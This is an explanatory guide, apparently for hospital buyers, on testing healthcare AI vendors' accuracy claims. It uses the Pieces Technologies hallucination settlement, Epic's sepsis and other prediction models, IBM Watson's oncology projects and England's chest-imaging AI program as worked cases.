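Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that reads hospital patients' records and drafts summaries and notes for staff. A hallucination is content an AI system produces with no basis in its input, though Pieces used the word for any incorrect or misleading output. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" ones below 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

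By the rule of three, supporting that number takes about 300,000 checked notes with no severe hallucinations. A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 474,000. Pieces' software had drafted more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, so the company had enough notes, but checking them is slow. In a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI company Mendel, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label the errors in one AI summary, Clinical Trials Arena reported. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or 230 years of full-time work for one person. Someone looking only for severe errors would be quicker, but even at five minutes per summary the job would take more than 12 years.

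Pieces used software for most of the checking. Its system picked summaries at random, and a second AI compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries and corrected them, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive. This is a sensible way to look for rare errors, but the resulting rate is a minimum because it counts only errors that the second AI flagged and the physician confirmed.

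The size of the undercount depends on how many errors the checker misses. Abridge, another maker of clinical documentation software, tested two automated checkers and found that one caught 97% of invented content and the other 82%, according to HLTH's *Abridge Outlines Approach to Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Clinical Notes* (2025). If Pieces' checker caught 82% of severe errors, a measured rate of 1 per 100,000 would mean a real rate of about 1.2, a difference too small to matter to a buyer. If it caught only a tenth of them, the real rate would be 10 per 100,000. A vendor can estimate the miss rate with fairly little work by planting severe errors in a few hundred notes. If the checker catches all of 300 planted errors, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 1%, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

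### What counts as severe, and out of how many

Pieces judged severity with its own classification, which it had spent several years building. It said the industry had no standard one, and no one has shown otherwise. But a buyer who doesn't know how Pieces defined severity cannot tell what the rate means. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* gives an example in which a patient mentions taking paracetamol "when needed", and the AI's note gives a dose of 500mg twice daily. That error would be harmless for most patients but might not be for someone with liver disease, and a classification has to assign it a severity.

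Hallucinations of any severity are far more common than 1 in 100,000. TORTUS, which also makes software for clinical notes, ran an automated detector on more than 500,000 consultations and found hallucinations in over 150,000, about 30%. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. That rate is about 20 times lower, but it is per sentence rather than per consultation. If a note has 20 sentences and each has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 26% of notes contain at least one, which is close to TORTUS's 30%.

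Neither figure contradicts Pieces' claim, because its product does a different job and its advertised rate covered only severe errors. But if Pieces' software invented something in 30% of its notes, the advertised rate would mean that only one in 30,000 of those notes contained a severe error. That is hard to believe unless "severe" is defined narrowly.

Pieces' own figures also changed by a factor of 100. In August 2023, a press release from Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of "less than 0.1%", or 1 in 1,000, and wrote it as "<.001" at the top. The later advertisements gave less than 0.001%. Across 5.4 million summaries, that lowers the limit from 5,400 severe errors to 54. The software may have improved that much, and Ruben Amarasingham, the chief executive, said in 2023 that it was on track for less than one severe error per million summaries. But adding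 a percent sign to ".001" would also lower the rate by a factor of 100, so a buyer should ask for the number of severe errors and the number of summaries checked.

According to the same press release, Pieces had written its first million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. At that rate, 300,000 summaries would cover perhaps 22,000 patients. A mistake about a patient's allergies in Monday's summary could easily reappear in Tuesday's, so these summaries are weaker evidence than 300,000 summaries of different patients would be.

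A hospital may not need such a low rate. Pieces noted that some studies found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. A whole record has more room for mistakes than one summary, so the comparison favors the software. Even so, a tool that makes one severe error per 1,000 notes could well do better than tired doctors, and about 3,000 notes with no severe errors would be enough to support a claim of that rate.

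### The Texas settlement

On September 18, 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of its products (Texas Attorney General, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement...*, 2024). At least four major Texas hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time.

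The settlement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise about future conduct, and runs for five years. Whenever Pieces advertises an accuracy figure for its AI, it must either disclose what the figure means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must also tell customers about the known risks and limits of its products, the data and models behind them, and any financial arrangement with people who endorse them. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, suggest that other buyers turn these terms into questions for their own suppliers.

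Texas imposed no fine, and Pieces did not admit wrongdoing. The company said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention safety, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024).

The settlement does not prove that the advertised rate was false. Paxton's office gave no rate of its own in its announcement and did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated. The company's denial does not include what a buyer would need: the number of summaries checked, the checker's miss rate and the definition of "severe". A reasonable buyer would treat "less than 1 per 100,000" as unsupported and rely on whatever upper limit the company's counts can justify.

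Hospitals kept buying the software. The MetroHealth System chose it in April 2025 for inpatient and outpatient care, according to MetroHealth (2025). SmarterDx reported that Pieces later joined a larger group, Smarter Technologies, and that Pieces' software had by then produced more than 10 million documents. These customers presumably found the drafts useful, but drafts can be useful whether the software makes 1 severe error per 10,000 notes or 1 per 100,000.

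### Four formats, from weakest to strongest

A buyer can often choose how a vendor demonstrates its product, and some formats give the vendor much less room to select what the buyer sees. The table starts with the weakest format.

| Format | What a good result shows | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The system produced these outputs at least once | How many tries did each clip take? What exactly did the system receive as input? Can we see the uncut recording? |
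| Live showing by the vendor | The system works at normal speed on cases the vendor prepared | Who chose the cases? Can we change a detail or add a case of our own now? Is this the version on sale? Does any person help it behind the scenes? |
| Vendor-run test on the buyer's cases | The system can handle the buyer's kind of records | Did the vendor's staff see the answers? How many times did they run each case? Did they return every output, unedited? Who graded them? |
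| Buyer-run test on hidden cases | How often the system succeeds on the buyer's cases | How many cases are there, and did we pick them at random? Do the graders know which notes the AI wrote? Would they notice a serious error? |

A buyer learns most from a live demonstration by changing the record the software is given. If the vendor's software summarizes a prepared record well, a doctor in the audience can change the patient's recorded kidney function or delete the list of medicines, then ask for a new summary. Handling three or four such changes well is stronger evidence of a system's ability than completing a long rehearsed script. A vendor's refusal to allow changes is also informative, though it may have an innocent reason, such as a demonstration version that can't accept new data.

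A vendor-run test on the buyer's cases can look stricter than it is. If the vendor takes the records away and returns the notes a week later, it can run each case ten times and keep the best output, or have an employee edit it. When Ontario was choosing AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical visit and draft the clinical note, it accepted notes that vendors had generated offline. A buyer can prevent most of this selection and editing by watching the run, or by setting a deadline of an hour for several hundred cases.

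In the strongest kind of demonstration, the hospital keeps the test cases private, runs the software with its own staff and counts every failure. Recent cases are best because the model cannot have trained on them. The hospital should also use each set of cases only once per vendor, since a vendor that learns which cases its product failed can make it pass them without fixing the underlying weakness.

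The number of cases still matters. If a system makes no severe errors on 20 hidden cases, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as about 14%. A vendor's own test on 2,000 cases, with a complete log and an outside grader, may well be better evidence than a hospital's test on 20. A small hospital that can check only a few hundred notes could pool its results with others that use the same version. If ten hospitals each checked 300 notes and found no severe errors, their 3,000 notes would be enough to support a claim of less than one severe error per 1,000 notes.

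## Adjust the accuracy figures a vendor reports

An accuracy figure from a test on thousands of patients deserves more trust than a demonstration, but it can still be higher than the accuracy a hospital would get if it bought the product. The best evidence of how much higher comes from Epic's prediction models. Epic builds these models into its records system and tells customers each one's AUROC. It has so many customers that outside researchers have tested several of the models at dozens of hospitals.

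### Why Epic's first sepsis model scored 0.63 at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Karandeep Singh, of the Michigan team, traced the gap between Epic's 0.76–0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 to how Epic had defined what the model should predict. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if a hospital had billed for it, although hospitals bill differently. It also dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh told the University of Michigan that the model had, in effect, learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it.

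Suppose a patient gets worse overnight. At 6 a.m. a doctor suspects an infection, orders blood cultures and starts antibiotics. The orders go into the record, and the patient's score rises because the model uses antibiotics as an input. At 8 a.m. the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis up to two hours early, although the doctor had already suspected an infection and started treatment.

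*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by scoring the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, each time excluding more of the late predictions. The strictest test included only predictions made before staff first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which are all signs that someone suspects sepsis.

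| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff appeared to suspect sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A company could truthfully advertise the 0.87 figure. But a doctor who wants to be warned about sepsis that nobody has noticed needs the figure in the last row, where the model did no better than guessing. The last row applies to most cases, because staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases.

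The 0.47 is a little unfair to Epic, however, because any model has less data to work with early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two tests. Epic's fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so more than half of Epic's drop may come from the difficulty of predicting early rather than from having fewer doctors' orders to copy. A lactate order is also an imperfect sign that the doctor has recognized sepsis.

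### Missed cases, false alarms and Epic's reply

At the alert threshold Michigan used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while sending alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Only 12% of the alerted patients developed sepsis, so staff who checked each patient at the first alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case.

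Epic replied that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians might otherwise miss, and that it would probably have found 183 of them in the Michigan data. TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics* quotes this reply, along with Epic's complaints that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital and had chosen a threshold that flags many patients. The 183 patients count in the model's favor, since they had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. But Michigan's threshold produced alerts for about 7,000 hospitalizations, or 38 for each of those patients, and staff would have had to take the right alerts seriously to help them.

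The complaint about the threshold explains some of the false alarms but not the AUROC of 0.63, which covers all thresholds. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. The complaint about tuning is fairer, but a hospital that read "0.76 to 0.83" on Epic's information sheet still needed to know whether it would get that accuracy before or after tuning.

Epic's best argument was that sepsis has no single accepted definition, as a spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). Sepsis-3, the current international consensus definition, did not exist when Epic built its first model. Later evidence shows how much the choice of definition can change a model's measured accuracy. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of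 scores from Epic's second version, for the same patients at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition US health officials use for surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3 and 0.94 with the one used for hospital quality reporting.

That spread of 0.09 is more than half the distance between Michigan's 0.63 and the middle of Epic's range. The two versions are different models, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale, but it supports Singh's view that Epic had not made an arithmetic error. A buyer still has to ask which definition matches the patients its own doctors want to identify.

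### How much accuracy six Epic models kept

The sepsis model is only one of Epic's models, and a notorious one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared them with Epic's own figures.

An AUROC of 0.5 takes no skill, so a fair comparison counts only the accuracy above 0.5. The share of it that survives outside the company's test is

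share kept = (outside AUROC − 0.5) / (reported AUROC − 0.5).

A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 halves the margin above guessing, from 0.30 to 0.15, although the score itself falls by only about a fifth. For the sepsis model, the table uses 0.795, the middle of Epic's range.

| Model | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Outside studies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU mortality | Death in intensive care patients | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 | 98% |
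| Deterioration | Unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 | 97% |
| Readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 | 87% |
| End of life | Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 | 67% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | Sepsis during the stay | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 | 51% |
| No-show | A missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 | 44% |

On average, the six models kept about 74% of their reported above-chance accuracy, but none came within five points of that average, so multiplying every vendor's above-chance accuracy by 0.74 would be unreliable. That rule would lower a reported AUROC of 0.80 to 0.72. The real figure would be 0.63 if the product behaved like the no-show model and 0.79 if it behaved like the ICU model. A hospital might well refuse the first and buy the second, but it can't tell from the average which one it is being offered.

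Six models are a poor guide to how a seventh will do. The shares have a standard deviation of 23 points, and the usual 95% prediction interval for one more model runs from about 9% to 138%. The next model could therefore lose almost everything or do better outside than the company claimed. The formula assumes a bell-shaped spread, which is doubtful here, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the details.

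All six models also come from one company, Epic. It trained them on data from a small number of hospitals, its customers enter data through the same software, and it has since replaced several of the models with newer versions. A practice at Epic that inflated one figure could easily have inflated others, so the six models provide less evidence than six independent cases would. None of them reads images or writes text, so nobody should apply the 74% to X-ray software.

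Research on other prediction models shows a change in the same direction. Patel and colleagues cite a large review of outside tests of heart disease models, by Wessler and colleagues (2021), as evidence that performance shifts when a model is used outside the hospitals and regions where it was developed. They also cite work showing that COVID-19 models needed updating before they could be used in new places and times. Some loss is therefore normal for medical models, whoever makes them, but its size has to be estimated for each product.

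The confidence interval around a vendor's figure doesn't help predict how much accuracy a model will lose at a new hospital. The interval accounts for chance variation in the patients tested, but not for how a new hospital's patients differ from them. Epic's interval for the end-of-life model was narrow, 0.89 to 0.90, yet the model lost a third of its above-chance accuracy. The interval for the deterioration model was much wider, 0.75 to 0.84, and that model lost almost none.

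### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to the next

The pooled figures average over large differences between hospitals that use the same model. Nine hospitals in one network tested the first sepsis model, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the share kept ranged from 14% to 75%. The deterioration model scored 0.85 at one hospital in a Connecticut system and 0.72 at another. For every model they pooled, Patel and colleagues attributed at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences rather than sampling error.

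A model's accuracy depends partly on a hospital's mix of patients. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In the nine-hospital data, the model scored 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at each of the two where fewer than 5% did. Patients who are very ill for other reasons have records much like those of patients with sepsis, so having many of them makes it harder to rank patients.

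The results for the end-of-life model show the same thing and partly support Epic. Among 215,731 people aged 65 or older, the model scored 0.82 and kept 82% of its above-chance accuracy. The pooled figure is lower, at 0.76, because the other two studies looked at cancer patients, for whom it scored 0.73 and 0.71. A health system that wants to screen its older patients should use the 0.82 figure, and a cancer clinic should expect about 0.72.

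Including many easy cases raises the figure instead. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.89 across all 198,494 hospital visits, using the Sepsis-3 definition. About two thirds of those were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Hardly any of these patients had sepsis, so a model that ranks them low gets a much higher AUROC. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to the hospital, the AUROC was 0.75. If a vendor quotes 0.89 to a hospital that wants help on its wards, the figure is accurate but mostly reflects patients who were never admitted.

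Other causes are harder to separate. A model can fit chance patterns in data from the few hospitals where it was trained. Treatment and record-keeping change over the years, and hospitals differ in when they order tests. A clearly defined outcome probably helps, since death and transfer to intensive care are easier to define than sepsis. But the no-show model kept the smallest share of its reported accuracy, even though a missed appointment is as clearly defined as any outcome in the table.

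### Where a fixed discount goes wrong

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It switched to the Sepsis-3 definition, used a more flexible kind of model, and let each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. A reader who applied the 74% rule would have expected about 0.76 elsewhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92 at four health systems. The model's above-chance accuracy averaged 108% of what Epic had claimed, so any discount would have made a reader's estimate of the average too low.

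The comparison has some weaknesses. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients. The researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour before a blood count was available, between 10% and 30% of cases, because Epic advises that early scores without one are unreliable. Staff also saw the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that define a case. But tuning and feedback can't explain the whole result. Tuttle and colleagues tested the untuned version at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area, where staff did not see the scores, and found 0.86 per hospital stay, at the top of Epic's range.

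The old version, running in the background on the same patients at the four systems, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, so at one of them even the criticized model slightly exceeded Epic's original range of 0.76 to 0.83. Michigan's 0.63 was a sound measurement at Michigan, but headline writers who treated it as the model's accuracy everywhere made the same kind of mistake as a customer who trusted Epic's range.

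The new version of Epic's model also seems to depend less on doctors' orders. At the four systems, it still scored 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used the first lactate test as the cutoff, but that is still much higher than the first version's 0.47.

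When asked about the 2026 meta-analysis, Epic pointed to the results from the four systems and said its own guidance also advises testing and customizing models locally, according to the health care reporter Anuja Vaidya. That is a reasonable answer for customers who have upgraded, but in August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original sepsis model, compared with 95 using the new one. A buyer who reads a good result for "Epic's sepsis model" needs to check which version was tested.

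A model from outside Epic also performed well at new hospitals. Duke Health developed Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals, and *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, with little variation between sites. Duke researchers took part in the study, so it was not fully independent. The study also covered only emergency departments, where the Mass General Brigham data gave the most favorable figures. Neither limitation is nearly serious enough to make an AUROC above 0.9 a poor result.

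### Per hospital stay or per prediction

At the Tufts hospitals, the second version's AUROC was 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. The two figures differ because of how the researchers combined the scores, which the model recalculates every 15 minutes.

For the per-stay figure, Tuttle and colleagues gave each stay a single score. They used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient didn't develop sepsis. For the per-prediction figure, they took the highest score of the previous two hours at each hour of the stay, checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, and averaged the hourly results.

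If a patient sets off false alerts on Monday and Tuesday, then a correct one on Thursday, a few hours before sepsis begins, the per-stay method records one success and discards the two false alerts. A patient who never gets sepsis but sets off five alerts in a week counts as one false alarm. Short stays also make the model look more accurate, because half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours and had little time to set off an alert. The typical patient with sepsis stayed almost a week.

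At the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the per-stay method gave six false alerts for each true one, and the per-prediction method gave about 24. A hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch can reasonably use the per-stay figure. Nurses who answer each alert as it arrives will see a rate closer to the per-prediction figure.

The 0.62 is lower than other researchers have found. Per-prediction AUROCs for sepsis over the next 4 or 12 hours were between 0.75 and 0.86 at the four health systems, and the AUROC at Mass General Brigham was 0.84. The Tufts figure may be lower because the model was untuned and because of the hourly averaging. Most sepsis begins soon after arrival, and comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay excludes any accuracy the model gains from that pattern.

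The alert counts varied much less across the four health systems than the AUROCs did. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Hospitals with quite different AUROCs can therefore expect roughly the same workload for each case they catch, which is a good reason to ask the vendor for alert counts as well.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for several hours after staff dismiss one. Muting cut the number of alerts at the four systems, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate. In the Tufts data, muting for eight hours lowered the per-prediction AUROC to 0.53. Muting after an early false alert could suppress a later correct one.

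### Working out how many alerts will be correct

If the vendor doesn't give a positive predictive value, or gives one from a hospital with a different amount of illness, the buyer can calculate it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

At the Tufts hospitals, the per-stay sensitivity was 62%, the specificity was 87.6%, and the prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) was 3.3%. Out of 10,000 stays, 330 involve sepsis, and the model flags 62% of them, or about 205. It also wrongly flags 12.4% of the other 9,670, or about 1,199. Of the 1,404 flagged stays, 205 involve sepsis, or 14.6%. Tuttle and colleagues reported 14.5%, and the difference is due to rounding.

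Putting a different prevalence into the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they often don't. Among Tufts patients over 69, 7.0% had sepsis. With the overall sensitivity and specificity, the formula predicts that 27% of alerts for these patients will be correct. The real figure was 13.7%, because the model wrongly flagged almost a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Sepsis was a tenth as common among patients under 34, yet 22.9% of their alerts were correct. A hospital with many elderly patients should ask for the sensitivity and specificity in that age group before using the formula.

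Thresholds do not transfer reliably between hospitals either. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version of Epic's model, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the model's AUROC would not have shown this.

### How to adjust a reported figure

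Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a model that predicts kidney injury, with a reported AUROC of 0.85. The hospital admits 500 patients a week, and 15 of them develop the condition.

The hospital should first find out what the 0.85 measures. It should ask which definition of kidney injury the vendor used, which patients were included, whether the figure is per stay or per prediction, and whether it counts predictions made after doctors had begun to act. If any answer differs from the way the hospital would use the model, the vendor can usually recalculate the figure from data it already has. The hospital should make this correction before applying any discount, because the correction can be larger. For Epic's first sepsis model, removing predictions made after doctors had begun to act lowered the figure from 0.87 to 0.62.

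Hospitals can also use published results to check roughly whether a vendor's figure is plausible. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of models for emergency departments, reports AUROCs of about 0.78 to 0.94 from developers' own tests, with the lowest for models that used little more than vital signs. If a vendor claims 0.93 for a sepsis model that uses only vital signs, the hospital should check whether the predictions came late or the patients were easy to classify before accepting the figure.

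Next, the hospital looks for outside tests of the same version. If there are several, it uses their results instead of discounting the vendor's figure. It should give the most weight to results from sites with similar patients, but also consider the full range, because its own result could fall anywhere in it.

For the many products without such tests, the Epic models provide a crude starting range. The table applies the lowest, average and highest shares to the vendor's 0.85. Each AUROC is converted into alerts using a threshold that gives 10% of healthy patients a false alarm, on the assumption that scores follow bell curves of equal width in ill and healthy patients.

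| Share of above-chance accuracy kept | AUROC | Cases caught per week, out of 15 | False alarms per week | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the vendor's figure) | 0.85 | 9 | 49 | 15% |
| 98% | 0.84 | 8 | 49 | 15% |
| 74% | 0.76 | 6 | 49 | 11% |
| 44% | 0.66 | 4 | 49 | 7% |

If catching four cases a week, as in the bottom row, would justify 49 false alarms, the hospital can go ahead with a trial despite the uncertainty. If even nine cases would not, it can stop there. It needs a better estimate only if the answer changes between rows.

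Some facts about the product justify a higher or lower estimate within the range. A figure from hospitals that played no part in building the model needs a much smaller discount, because it already reflects most of the usual loss of accuracy. Retraining the model on local patients is another reason to expect a result near the top of the range. A lower estimate is justified if the model was tested at only one site, if its inputs include doctors' orders, or if it will be used on a narrower or sicker group than the vendor tested. The size of the adjustment is a matter of judgment, because six models are too few to measure each factor's effect.

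The best estimate comes from running the model silently, scoring the hospital's own patients without showing anyone the scores. Patel and colleagues recommend this as the minimum before any hospital switches a model on. About 100 patients with the condition are enough to measure an AUROC near 0.75 to within roughly 0.06, and this hospital would see that many in seven weeks. The hospital can use the same data to choose its threshold and count the alerts that staff would have received. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor releases a new version, and be as ready to raise its estimate as to lower it.

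## Estimate the chance that an announced product reaches routine use

A model can keep its accuracy at a new hospital and still go unused if the hospital never connects it to the records system, runs out of money or loses interest. The chance of routine use therefore needs its own estimate. A good starting point is a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in a group of past cases. The hard part is choosing that group, which forecasters call the reference class.

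Two well-documented cases show how much the choice matters. In one, a famous hospital and a famous company spent $62 million on a joint project that never reached clinical use. In the other, a government program that started with funding and willing hospitals ran very late but still reached most of those hospitals.

### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

In October 2013, the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston and IBM held a news conference about the Oncology Expert Advisor. This program used Watson, the IBM software that had won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, to read patient records and medical literature and suggest treatments. The Texas Tribune reported that the event included a demonstration on individual leukemia patients, with 25,000 past cases loaded into the computer. Manoj Saxena, who ran IBM's Watson business, said it "learns and grows like humans do".

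The software was supposed to help oncologists in community hospitals treat patients as well as MD Anderson's own doctors did, according to the technology magazine CIO. The work began under a June 2012 contract, which the two sides extended 12 times. The software was first meant to advise on myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukemia. Eight months later the project expanded to include five kinds of leukemia, and two years after that it added lung cancer.

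Auditors from the University of Texas System, which MD Anderson belongs to, examined the project in the fall of 2016. By then it had cost $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Almost $40 million had gone to IBM and more than $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. As of September 2016, no doctor was using the system to treat patients, and no other hospital had tried it. IBM had stopped supporting the pilot version on September 1. MD Anderson had also replaced its records system with Epic's that year, and nobody had updated the Oncology Expert Advisor to work with it.

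The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, so their report does not prove that Watson gave bad advice. They warned readers not to treat it as an opinion on the system's "scientific basis or functional capabilities", which an outside consultant was reviewing. They criticized, among other things, six purchases made without competitive bidding, worth $51.4 million in total, two of which lacked a formal justification.

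IBM called the pilot "a success" and said MD Anderson could probably have taken it further, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. Staff had told the auditors that the system's lung cancer recommendations matched those of experts 90% of the time. Lynda Chin, who ran the project until she left MD Anderson in 2015, also called it a technical success in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She regarded it as a research experiment rather than an IT project. She rejected the finding that MD Anderson had paid for work it never received, and said the contractors had delivered what the project needed by then, even though that differed from the wording of contracts written 18 months earlier. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, accepted that research goals shift, but wrote that the records were too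 incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

Chin and IBM may well be right about the technology, but that would only slightly change a forecast of routine use. The project had no connection to the hospital's current records, and Chin told the Wall Street Journal that the partner hospitals had shown a "lack of engagement or interest". A reader in October 2013 could not have foreseen the change of records system, but could have asked which hospital outside MD Anderson had agreed to use the software, when it would start, and who would pay once the pilot ended. Without good answers, the announcement was evidence of little more than a research project.

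### Watson for Oncology

IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained. Hospitals in several countries used it, so it got further than the Houston project. Counting "IBM Watson" as a single failure to deploy merges two products with different histories.

Some doctors who used Watson were unimpressed. Respectful Insolence's *IBM Watson*, a post on an oncologist's blog, quotes a 2017 investigation by the health news site STAT. At a Florida hospital, Watson recommended a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already identified for a 73-year-old with lung cancer. One of them said the articles supplied with the recommendation gave him more confidence in the choice, but he had learned nothing new from the software. Hospitals also had to connect their records to Watson or pay people to type in the data.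 In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment that Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz of STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from 2017 that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations by Watson. According to the presentations, the cause was Watson's training, which had used at most a few hundred invented cases for each cancer instead of large numbers of real patients. In one example, Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the example came from a test of the system and that no real patient had received the advice.

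Most of the published evidence in Watson's favor came from agreement studies, which measure how often the software chose the same treatment as local doctors. In several, those doctors were a tumor board, a group of specialists who meet to decide how to treat each patient.

| Hospital | Cancer | Agreement with local doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Manipal, Bangalore, India | Lung | 96% |
| Manipal, Bangalore, India | Rectal | 93% |
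| Manipal, Bangalore, India | Colon | 81% |
| Bumrungrad, Bangkok, Thailand | Several types | 83% |
| Gachon Gil, Incheon, South Korea | High-risk colon | 73% |
| Gachon Gil, Incheon, South Korea | Stomach | 43% |
| A hospital in Denmark | Not specified | about 33% |

These percentages measure agreement with the tumor board, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Suppose Watson's recommendation matches the board's for 90 of 100 patients. Those 90 would have received the same treatment without Watson. For the other 10, an agreement study does not establish whether Watson or the board was right. Software that scored 100% would never change a treatment, although it might save time or reassure a doctor who works alone.

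Agreement also depends on how closely local practice resembles New York's. IBM attributed the low South Korean figures to differences in treatment guidelines, which is plausible, since stomach cancer is much more common in Asia. The figures are more useful for forecasting use than for judging quality, because doctors are unlikely to keep consulting software they usually overrule. The Danish hospital dropped the product for this reason.

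### England's chest-imaging program

In June 2023, NHS England, which runs the National Health Service in England, announced a £21 million fund for AI that helps staff read chest X-rays and CT scans. The money went to 12 imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organizations that run NHS hospitals. Unlike MD Anderson's partners, these hospitals had agreed to take part, and suppliers had to meet national requirements on device regulation and data protection before bidding.

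The program still fell behind almost at once. For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents. The networks should have signed contracts by November 2023, but the three that the researchers studied most closely signed 4, 6 and 10 months late.

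| Date | Months since the fund's announcement | Trusts using the tools | Share of 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (planned start) | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| May 2024 | 11 | the first few | |
| November 2024 | 17 | 24 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 24 | 43 | 65% |

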